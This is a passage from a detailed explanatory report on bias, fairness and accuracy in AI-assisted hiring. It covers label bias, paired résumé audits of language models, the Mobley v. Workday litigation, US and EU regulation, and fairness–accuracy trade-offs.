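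The person who does better in an ordinary interview has a 56% to 61% chance of being the better candidate, according to the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, quoted in Planet Money's *How To Make Job Interviews Less Horrible*. These figures are close to the table's second row.

Highhouse and Brooks, in *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, think psychologists should stop apologising for such numbers. They would call any validity above 0.28 large, and would compare a method with hiring at random instead of with perfect prediction, which no test can approach. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a test is worth using, but it doesn't help the 12 good workers who didn't get a job.

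### Assessments scored by machine learning

Newer systems score application forms, written answers and recorded interviews automatically. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016. The systems' scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The scores also predicted job performance about as well as ability tests do, which Campion puts at a correlation of 0.20 before corrections and 0.40 after them. None of the main studies found that machine scoring widened the gap in pass rates between groups, and some found that it narrowed the gap slightly.

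The 0.40 comes from a 2007 paper, which predates the revised estimates. Correcting 0.20 only for noise in performance ratings, using the 0.60 reliability that Sackett's team used, gives about 0.26. The evidence therefore suggests that machine scoring makes assessment cheaper and more consistent, but not that it makes performance much more predictable.

Applicants now use large language models too. Campion warns that these models make it easy to cheat on unsupervised tests, and that any written answer may now come from a machine. Researchers have few answers yet. If weak and strong applicants alike submit polished answers, written applications will carry less information about individuals, and accurate scores will move closer to group averages.

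### Whose judgement the label contains

Campion also writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". A program has no feelings about applicants, but it can learn bias from the labels people produce.

**Past hiring decisions** are the easiest label to collect, since every applicant has one. They reflect recruiters' judgement, so a system trained to predict them disadvantages the kinds of applicants recruiters used to pass over. In the best-known case, which became public in 2018, Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool because, as Xu and Zhang recount in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, it had learned from historical data to penalise graduates of women's colleges. The tool was not given applicants' sex, but college names served as a proxy for it.

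**Interview success** depends on the interviewers' judgement, and also on the applicant's if only those who accept the offer are labelled successful. Planet Money notes that employers tend to favour extroverted and good-looking people even where those qualities don't matter to the job. A system that predicts who will impress an interviewer will also favour such people.

**Supervisor ratings** come closer to the work itself, but they depend heavily on who does the rating. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) estimate that only 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings comes from the person rated. The rest comes from things like how strict the supervisor is and how well the two people get on. In *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, Oh and Le (2024) reply that reviews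 of the research put the reliability of ratings much higher, at 0.50 to 0.60. A system that measured everyone's true performance perfectly would have a correlation with one supervisor's ratings of only about 0.5 on Foster's figures, and between 0.71 and 0.77 on Oh and Le's.

Agreement between supervisors doesn't show that their ratings are fair. Foster and colleagues point out that if supervisors share a bias against a group, their ratings agree more and the bias counts as part of the rated person's performance. Averaging several ratings removes individual quirks but not a shared bias.

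**Retention** depends on many things, including harassment, long commutes and sick parents, although it looks more objective because a payroll system records it. If women leave a team because its manager treats them badly, a system trained on retention will learn to avoid hiring women for that team, and the manager's behaviour will count against future applicants.

**Sales** depend partly on the customers' judgement and partly on the manager's. Two equally good salespeople can bring in very different amounts if the manager gives one of them a richer district. When managers give the best districts to people they know, or customers prefer to buy from people like themselves, the system will give higher scores to applicants who resemble the salespeople who benefited.

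The label also determines how much weight each kind of evidence gets. According to Sackett's team, ability tests predict training results much better than they predict overall performance. An employer that uses training marks as its label will therefore give more weight to ability tests, which have the widest gap between Black and white applicants. If 20% of white applicants pass a cutoff, the gaps in the table of methods imply that about 5% of Black applicants would pass on an ability test and 14% on a structured interview. This choice of label may be reasonable, for example if the training is long and expensive, but the employer should know that it has this effect.

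### Cost in place of illness

The best measurements of how the choice of label can bias a system come from medicine. American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used system and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

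The system predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on white patients. If a health system spends $10,000 a year on a white patient and $8,000 on an equally ill Black patient, an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the white patient as needier. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients.

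Better information narrows the gap when scores drift towards group averages, but it would not have helped here because a more accurate system reproduces a skewed label more closely. The remedy is to train the system to predict something else.

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they had signs of illness as well as costs for the same patients. Few employers have a second, better measure of performance to compare with the one they use. Employers with several imperfect labels could at least train a system on each and check whether the same people rank highest.

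### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Another defect of performance, retention and sales is that they exist only for people the firm hired. An employer comparing groups can calculate the positive predictive value from how its hires turned out, but not the true positive rate, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have done well.

Training on these records can make a system's scores too high or too low. Suppose 200 people without a degree apply. Recruiters turn down 190 and hire ten whose portfolios impressed them, and eight of the ten do well. If the portfolios are not in the data, a system trained on the outcomes will give applicants without a degree a score of about 80%, although the other 190 might have done much worse. If recruiters had hired none of the 200, the system would have to extrapolate from the records of people with degrees.

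Past prejudice against a group can lead a system to favour that group. If recruiters demanded more of women than of men, the women they hired will probably outperform the men. A system trained on performance would then favour women, while one trained on the hiring decisions would mark them down.

Testing a system on past hires has the same weakness, because a system that ranks them very well could still badly misjudge the kind of person the firm never hired. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of rejected applicants. If a firm rejects 900 people, interviews 50 of them at random and finds four who are suitable, then about 70 of the 900 were probably suitable.

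### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2020) developed this idea more systematically. It studied a company that rejected most applicants on their résumés and hired only about 10% of the people it interviewed. According to MIT Sloan, the study compared three systems for choosing whom to interview. The first was trained on past records and then stayed fixed. The second was trained the same way but was updated with the results of new interviews. The third added a bonus to applicants' scores when those scores were uncertain.

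In a simple version, the bonus is one standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimated hiring rate is. If the firm has hired 30% of the 400 people it interviewed with a familiar background and 25% of the 16 with an unusual one, the standard errors are about 2 and 11 percentage points. Adding them gives 32% and 36%, so the applicant with the unusual background gets the interview. If the firm eventually interviews 100 such people in total and still hires only 25%, the bonus shrinks to 4 points, the sum drops to 29%, and the applicant with the familiar background goes first again.

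The system with the bonus raised the share of interviewees the firm would hire from 10% to 25%, and the share who were Black or Hispanic from 10% to 23%. The ordinary systems also improved the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters had. All three systems had the same goal, so the difference came from how they treated applicants they had little data on. Li and colleagues also found in simulations that exploration helped a system detect changes in the quality of applicants.

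These results have two limits. The researchers ran the systems on old records, so they had to estimate what would have happened to applicants whom the firm never interviewed. "Quality" here means getting and accepting an offer, which still depends on the interviewers' judgement. The study therefore shows that the company was overlooking people it would have wanted to hire, but it doesn't show that they would have done the job better.

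### Screening and final selection

A hiring system can explore at the interview stage because a mistake wastes only an interview. Xu and Zhang argue more generally that a system should choose the applicants with the highest expected performance when it makes the final choice, but take more risks when it only decides whom a manager will interview.

Suppose one applicant will certainly perform at 60 on a scale of 100, while another is equally likely to perform at 90 or at 10. The second applicant's average is 50, so a system making the final choice should choose the first. But if an interview would reveal how the second applicant would perform, the employer can hire the second if the answer is 90 and the first if it is 10, for an average of 75.

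Xu and Zhang argue that most methods for making hiring systems fairer ignore this, because their designers assume that the system's output is the final decision. Such methods often require a minimum impact ratio but, for legal reasons, cannot use applicants' group membership. They may then favour people who look like members of a minority on paper over the minority applicants who would do the job best. Designing the system as a screener eases this problem, because the system can put forward promising candidates whose ability is uncertain and leave the manager to find out more.

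The argument depends on good interviews. If the interviewer in the example could tell a 90 from a 10 only 63% of the time, the average result would be 60.2, barely better than hiring the safe applicant. Unstructured interviews have limited validity, so an employer that wants to interview riskier applicants should first improve its interviewing.

The two stages also need different metrics. In an early screen, the employer should measure the share of suitable people who get through for a given number of interviews, since anyone it rejects there disappears from its records. At the final stage, how well the selected people perform matters more.

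Adhvaryu, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Model Selection for Optimal Screening with AI in Hiring*, a draft paper, set the screening cutoff from the costs of each error. They include λ (lambda), the chance that a firm which wrongly rejects a qualified applicant will not find another:

cutoff = cost of an interview / [(1 + λ) × benefit of a qualified hire]

If a good hire is worth 1.5 interviews and λ is 2/3, the cutoff is 40%. If a good hire is worth 20 interviews, which seems more realistic, the cutoff falls to 3%.

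The researchers gave 253 online workers personality and reasoning tests, then customer-service tasks, and trained several kinds of model to predict who would do well. No model had the lowest cost in every labour market, and the lowest-cost model was not always the one that found the most qualified people. Some of the detailed results are doubtful. For a λ of 1/4, the draft uses a cutoff of 83% where its own formula gives 53%, so its comparison with the usual 50% cutoff does not test the lowest-cost rule.

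The label in this study also depends on the labour market. Adhvaryu and colleagues count the top 1 − λ of workers as qualified, which is the top 75% when good applicants are plentiful (λ = 1/4) and the top 25% when they are scarce (λ = 3/4). A mid-ranked worker would therefore be labelled qualified in the first market but not in the second, with the same performance.

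## What audits, courts and regulators have found in AI screening

Outsiders usually can't see a hiring system's applicant records or find out how anyone performed, but they can test the system with invented applicants. In a paired audit, researchers write two identical résumés, give one a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans, and compare the responses. If résumés with one kind of name consistently do better, the name must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

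### Identical résumés with different names

Economists developed this method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

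Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with fourteen language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model assessed one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview. For thirteen of the models, the researchers also compared men's and women's names. The table shows which candidates six of the models favoured, and by how many percentage points.

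| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White names, 2.1 | Men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.0 | Women, 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.7 | Women, 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.4 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. The two smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

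GPT-3.5 was about as biased as the human employers, or slightly more so. After adjusting for differences between employers and occupations, Gao's team puts the human gap at 1.6 points instead of 2.1. The researchers suspect that companies changed their models' behaviour in later training, but they did not test this. They also included only one model from 2023, which is too few to show that older models in general favoured white names.

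A model could have no average gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names and still decide many cases by the applicant's name, because choices in opposite directions cancel out in the average. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs. It chose only the white-sounding name in 953 and only the Black-sounding name in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.0 points implies that it chose only the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 pairs and only the white-sounding name in about 1,460.

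### Other cues and other questions

Real applications reveal identity through more than a name. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Each version had a name, a title such as "Mr." or "Mrs.", pronouns, and a line about memberships and languages. It also described the candidate in words that people associate with men, such as "decisive", or with women, such as "empathetic". Work history, education and skills stayed the same.

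Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini gave men an average estimate $899 higher. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

Part of the pay gap came from the descriptions. A separate test on 300 résumés varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

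A model that estimates a higher salary for "decisive" than for "empathetic" would put women at a disadvantage if referees describe them in warmer terms than men, as earlier research on recommendation letters found. This could happen even if the model does not respond to sex at all. The size of this effect outside the experiment is unknown, because Keita's team chose the words and a language model generated many of them.

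Whether an audit finds bias against men or women can also depend on whether it tests hiring or pay. In Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models read 120 résumés, rated how qualified each candidate was, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary. Overall, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and almost every model rated them as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all industries, and the largest gap was 11 cents, in one model's offers for consulting jobs. The experiment used old models because the work began as a 2024 thesis.

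The wording of a job advert can also affect how AI models rate candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Women got lower ratings when adverts included words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Non-white candidates got much lower ratings when adverts included the phrases "seamless cultural fit" or "polished professional style".

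These results probably exaggerate the effect on real applicants. The researchers told the models each candidate's sex or race outright, and a follow-up test identified that label as the main cause of the differences. In the test on women, the job titles changed along with the wording, from titles such as Patient Care Coordinator to ones such as Regional Director. The adverts in the test on race kept the same titles, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the wording.

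### Why the results conflict

Earlier studies disagree just as much. In the research that Keita and colleagues review, one team found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants and that acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the instructions. Another scored about 361,000 résumés and found that women received higher scores but Black men received lower ones. In Gao's experiment, GPT-3.5 favoured men when asked whether to interview someone. Gerszberg's team tested GPT-3.5 and other models, and almost all its results on hiring and qualifications favoured women.

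This is partly due to differences between models, but more to the instructions they were given. Keita's review describes an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The same models may therefore behave differently in an employer's software than they did with Gao's short, fixed instructions. In Gerszberg's experiment, asking models to explain their answers made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, which is like raising the cutoff.

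Researchers also measure different decisions. Suppose a system gives scores of 80.2 and 80.0 to two résumés that differ only in name. If the employer interviews everyone above 75, both people get an interview and the audit finds no gap. But if the employer interviews only the higher scorer, the same name wins every time. This may partly explain why white names won 85% of comparisons in Wilson and Caliskan's study of résumé searches, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it, while Gao's yes-or-no questions produced gaps of a few points.

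An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the model inside its software. It would have to test the whole system with its own job adverts, instructions and selection method, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What a paired audit cannot detect

A paired audit can show whether a system reacts to a cue such as a name, but not whether equally able people from different groups have the same chance of an interview. Reich's credit-scoring model did not use education, so an audit that changed only the applicant's education would have found no gap. Yet among people who went on to pay their bills, those with less education were less likely to be approved.

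An employer could guarantee a perfect result in a name audit by deleting the names. But if its system deducted points for any break in employment, it would still reject able women who had stopped work to raise children more often than equally able men who had not. Conversely, a system that slightly favours Black-sounding names fails the audit, even if the preference partly offsets an unfair disadvantage elsewhere in the résumé.

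To compare error rates, researchers need to know who would have done the job well, including people the employer rejected. None of these audits can show this, because their applicants are invented and never start work. Autor and Scarborough's study of a retail firm comes closer because it followed real employees, but it had no outcomes for rejected applicants.

Adhvaryu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone in their study both the screening tests and the job tasks. A larger experiment of this kind, with enough people from each group, could measure true positive rates directly.

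### How American law measures a disparity

Courts rarely have such data either, so American law starts with selection rates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans deliberate discrimination by employers. It also restricts practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and a case about it can have three stages.

1. The applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order in a lawsuit over hiring software, gives the same three requirements for a claim about age.
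2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

Federal guidelines from 1978 added a rule of thumb for the first stage, called the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate counts as initial evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

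Whether a gap violates the rule depends heavily on how selective the employer is. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 points would produce an impact ratio of 0.96 if half the applicants with white-sounding names got interviews, but 0.79 if only a tenth did. By the same calculation, the human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had an impact ratio of about 0.67.

An employer can also pass the four-fifths rule while treating suitable men and women very unequally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 20 of each are suitable. The employer selects 20 men, 18 of them suitable, and 18 women, only 5 of them suitable. The impact ratio is 0.9, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but a suitable man has a 90% chance of selection and a suitable woman has a 25% chance.

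Accuracy matters at the second stage, because employers usually defend a test with evidence that it predicts performance. If the test fails the four-fifths rule, the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores prevents the employer from adding points to one group's scores or giving that group a lower cutoff. The employer can still change the test, the label or the cutoff for everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, interviewing the top three bands instead of the top one raised the impact ratio from 0.16 to 0.66.

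The third stage gives employers a reason to look for such changes before anybody sues. On Sackett's figures, replacing an ability test with a structured interview would improve prediction and could raise the impact ratio for Black applicants from about 0.25 to 0.70. The employer might answer that interviewing thousands of people costs too much, and a court would have to decide whether the interview was a realistic alternative. This search is easier with software, because a developer can train many versions of a system and may find equally accurate ones with different selection rates.

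### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case about AI screening is against Workday, whose software helps employers handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours.

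Mobley and the people who later joined him allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff, and that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. They say a system could infer Mobley's race from his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Workday denies all this, saying its tools consider only qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

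A hundred rejections in a row is a good reason to investigate the software, but it doesn't show that the software was responsible. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and that employers made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. But applicants' chances differ widely, and the people who join a lawsuit like this are the ones who kept being rejected.

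The court has mostly ruled on which claims can go ahead. In January 2024 it dismissed the first version of the case because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. In July 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer, it accepted a different theory, that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates over to its software. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

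In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations of a common policy, without proving them. The judge reasoned that the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

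On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed further claims under California's employment discrimination law and one plaintiff's claim under federal disability law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The disability claim alleges that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave, and Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Reuters report, mentions gaps in employment as another example. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a claim based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

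None of these rulings finds that the software discriminated against anyone. The evidence that could settle the question is also hard to get. Workday says it tests its tools rigorously for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not see the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no right to obtain them on demand.

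The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action, which would cover people who have not signed up individually. Workday opposed this in November and also asked the court to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it.

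Workday also says that the plaintiffs report being ignored or rejected both by the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and by nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit will report rejections from almost everywhere. A better test would compare the selection rates of all older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. The judge will hear both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027.

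### Regulation in the United States and Europe

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case, but its priorities have since changed. An executive order of April 2025, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Colosimo, in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, reports that the commission adopted this policy in June 2026 and decided to concentrate on intentional discrimination, including company diversity programmes that use quotas.

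On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII. Applicants can still sue and use selection rates as evidence, but employers lose a familiar benchmark. According to the National Law Review, the government's timetable projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other federal agencies.

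The commission voted the same day to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' employees. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, reports that the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The figures covered only people already employed, so they could not show how many applicants from each group a company had rejected. Investigators could still use them to find companies worth examining, and the magistrate judge in the Workday case ordered Workday to hand over its own reports as relevant evidence.

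Some states and cities have instead tightened their rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not reveal a disparity by age like the one Mobley alleges. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

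California's law may reach furthest because of where the software companies are based. Workday argued that the law should not protect people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. Judge Lin disagreed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. If that reasoning stands, a rejected applicant in Ohio could sue a California supplier under California law.

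The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. It will require suppliers to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document what they have done and make human oversight possible, even if nobody has complained. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. They do not include a numerical limit like the four-fifths rule, so suppliers will have to decide which disparities to measure and how large a disparity is acceptable.

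Human oversight may also achieve less than regulators hope. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

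## Whether fairer predictions must be less accurate

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Cofone (2025) disputes the common assumption that, in general, reducing a disparity makes predictions worse, and gives examples of this assumption from industry and government. Google warned in its 2020 advice on regulating AI that fairness methods "may require tradeoffs in terms of general accuracy or efficiency", and in a 2023 funding call DARPA, the US military's research agency, described the trade-off as well studied. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support the assumption, but these theorems assume that the information, the label and the measure of fairness stay the same, and a real employer can change all three.

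### The best accuracy at each level of fairness

With those three things fixed, each level of fairness has a highest accuracy that any rule can reach. A graph of these best results is called the fairness–accuracy frontier. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, measure it as the performance lost compared with the best rule under no fairness requirement. Demanding more fairness can never reduce this loss. Every rule that keeps the gap in selection rates below two percentage points also keeps it below five, so the best rule under the stricter limit cannot perform better than the best rule under the looser one.

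Fairer predictions can be only slightly less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 job applicants, the most accurate rule interviewed only the 50 people with a 60% chance of being suitable, and its impact ratio was 0.16. Interviewing someone with a 40% chance instead of rejecting them raises the chance of an error from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.2 errors on average. The same change adds 0.5 errors for someone with a 25% chance and 0.92 for someone with a 4% chance. The employer therefore adds the fewest errors if it raises the less favoured group's selection rate by interviewing some of the group's 30 members who have a 40% chance.

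| Requirement | Extra people interviewed from the less favoured group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.5% |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 20 | 82.1% |
| Equal true positive rates | 21 | 82.1% |
| Equal selection rates | 26 | 82.0% |

Equalising selection rates adds about five errors per 1,000 applicants. Menon and Williamson prove that each further step towards equal selection rates adds at least as many errors as the last. Here, if the employer ran out of people with a 40% chance, the number of extra errors per person would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

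Some fairness also requires no loss of accuracy, because the most accurate rule may already meet a mild requirement. Menon and Williamson show that an employer can demand more fairness without losing accuracy when the evidence that predicts success has little connection with group membership.

Equalising selection rates with the smallest increase in errors does not always help the less favoured group. Suppose a missed suitable person counts as four errors and a wasted interview as one, so the employer interviews everyone with at least a 25% chance of being suitable. This selects 38% of the less favoured group and 58% of the more favoured group. Closing that gap with the fewest added errors means rejecting 117 people in the more favoured group who have a 25% chance. The error total rises from 415 to 444, and nobody in the less favoured group gains an interview.

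### Different cutoffs for different groups

The rules in the table use a lower cutoff for the less favoured group. If an employer selects a set number of people from a group, it makes the fewest errors by taking those with the highest scores, so the best rule always has a cutoff within each group. A fairness requirement changes how many people the employer takes from each group, which moves the cutoffs apart.

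Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two fairness measures in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). "Equal opportunity" requires equal true positive rates across groups, and "equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates. Their method takes an existing system's scores and, without retraining the system, finds the cutoffs that meet the chosen requirement and keep prediction error as low as possible. They prove that no other method does better if the original scores are the best possible ones.

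Equalized odds can require some random decisions. Suppose half of each group is suitable, and the employer has only yes-or-no predictions. These have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in the first group, and 70% and 30% in the second. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to replace a third of the decisions about the first group with coin tosses, which changes its rates to 70% and 30%.

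Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the decision-maker now loses out when its predictions about the second group are poor, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group. But suitable people in the first group also lose out, since their chance of selection falls from 80% to 70%.

The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores prevents American employers from using different cutoffs for different groups. With one cutoff for everyone, the trade-off in the example is much worse. Interviewing everyone with a chance of at least 40% lowers accuracy to 79.5% and raises the impact ratio only to 0.31.

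### Estimating the frontier

The frontier depends on each person's true chance of success, which nobody can observe. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the frontier from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, if 70 out of 100 people say that a photograph shows a cat, its soft label is 70%. The method needs only these probabilities and each case's group, not its features.

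For equal selection rates, the best cutoffs have a simple form:

group's cutoff = 1/2 ± λ / (2 × group's share of the population)

The sign is minus for the group with the lower selection rate and plus for the other. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because each changed decision has a larger effect on its selection rate. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a λ of 0.081 gives cutoffs of 40% for the less favoured group and 57% for the other. The employer therefore interviews extra people with a 40% chance in the less favoured group but still interviews everyone with a 60% chance in the other.

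Sharma's team uses one part of the data to calculate the cutoffs for a given λ and another part to estimate the errors and the gap between groups. A search then narrows the range of λ until the gap reaches the desired size. Repeating this for different gaps traces the whole frontier.

The researchers compared the estimated frontier with four existing methods on artificial data, small photographs labelled by many people, and a standard dataset on American incomes. Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had fewer errors at each level of fairness than the existing methods, as a true limit should. The exception was MIFPO, which often gave lower error figures for equal selection rates. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to MIFPO calculating a different limit, which may be impossible for any rule to reach.

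Many of the existing methods also made clearly more errors than the best possible rule when they had no fairness requirement to meet. Some of the accuracy loss blamed on fairness may therefore come from a poor method. The frontier would be harder for an employer to estimate than it was for the researchers, because each employee has only one outcome and no panel of judges can supply a probability. For the income data, the researchers took their soft labels from an ordinary prediction model, so the result depends on how good that model's scores are.

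### Rules that cannot use group membership

Some engineers try to satisfy both the ban and a fairness requirement by using group membership during training but not when the system makes decisions. Menon and Williamson's formula for the best rule of this kind replaces the two group cutoffs with a separate cutoff for each person. If men and women are equally numerous and men have the higher selection rate, the formula is:

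person's cutoff = ordinary cutoff + λ × (chance that the person is a man − 1/2)

Suppose the ordinary cutoff is 50% and λ is 0.2. An applicant whose application looks 90% likely to come from a man needs a score of 58%, while one whose application looks 10% likely to come from a man needs 42%. A woman whose record resembles a typical man's therefore faces the higher cutoff, even though the requirement is meant to help women. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the best rule makes the same kind of person-by-person adjustment when there are several protected characteristics.

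*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates the problem with invented hiring data. Past hiring depended only on experience, and women had about 5 years on average while men had about 11. Women also tended to have longer hair. A system that could not use applicants' sex nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less experience.

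The researchers then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information in the applications only weakly indicated sex. The fairness requirement still led the system to reject 43 people it would otherwise have admitted, including five women whose records resembled men's. Many of the people who benefited were men whose records resembled women's.

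Separate cutoffs worked better than a restricted system that could not use applicants' sex. The impact ratio was 0.71 without a fairness requirement and at most 0.78 with the restricted system. Separate cutoffs could raise it to almost 1 while lowering accuracy by less than one further percentage point. On four of five public datasets, separate cutoffs brought the ratio to about 1 at the same accuracy as the restricted system. On the fifth, which covered incomes, the ratio was 0.53 with separate cutoffs and 0.29 with the restricted system.

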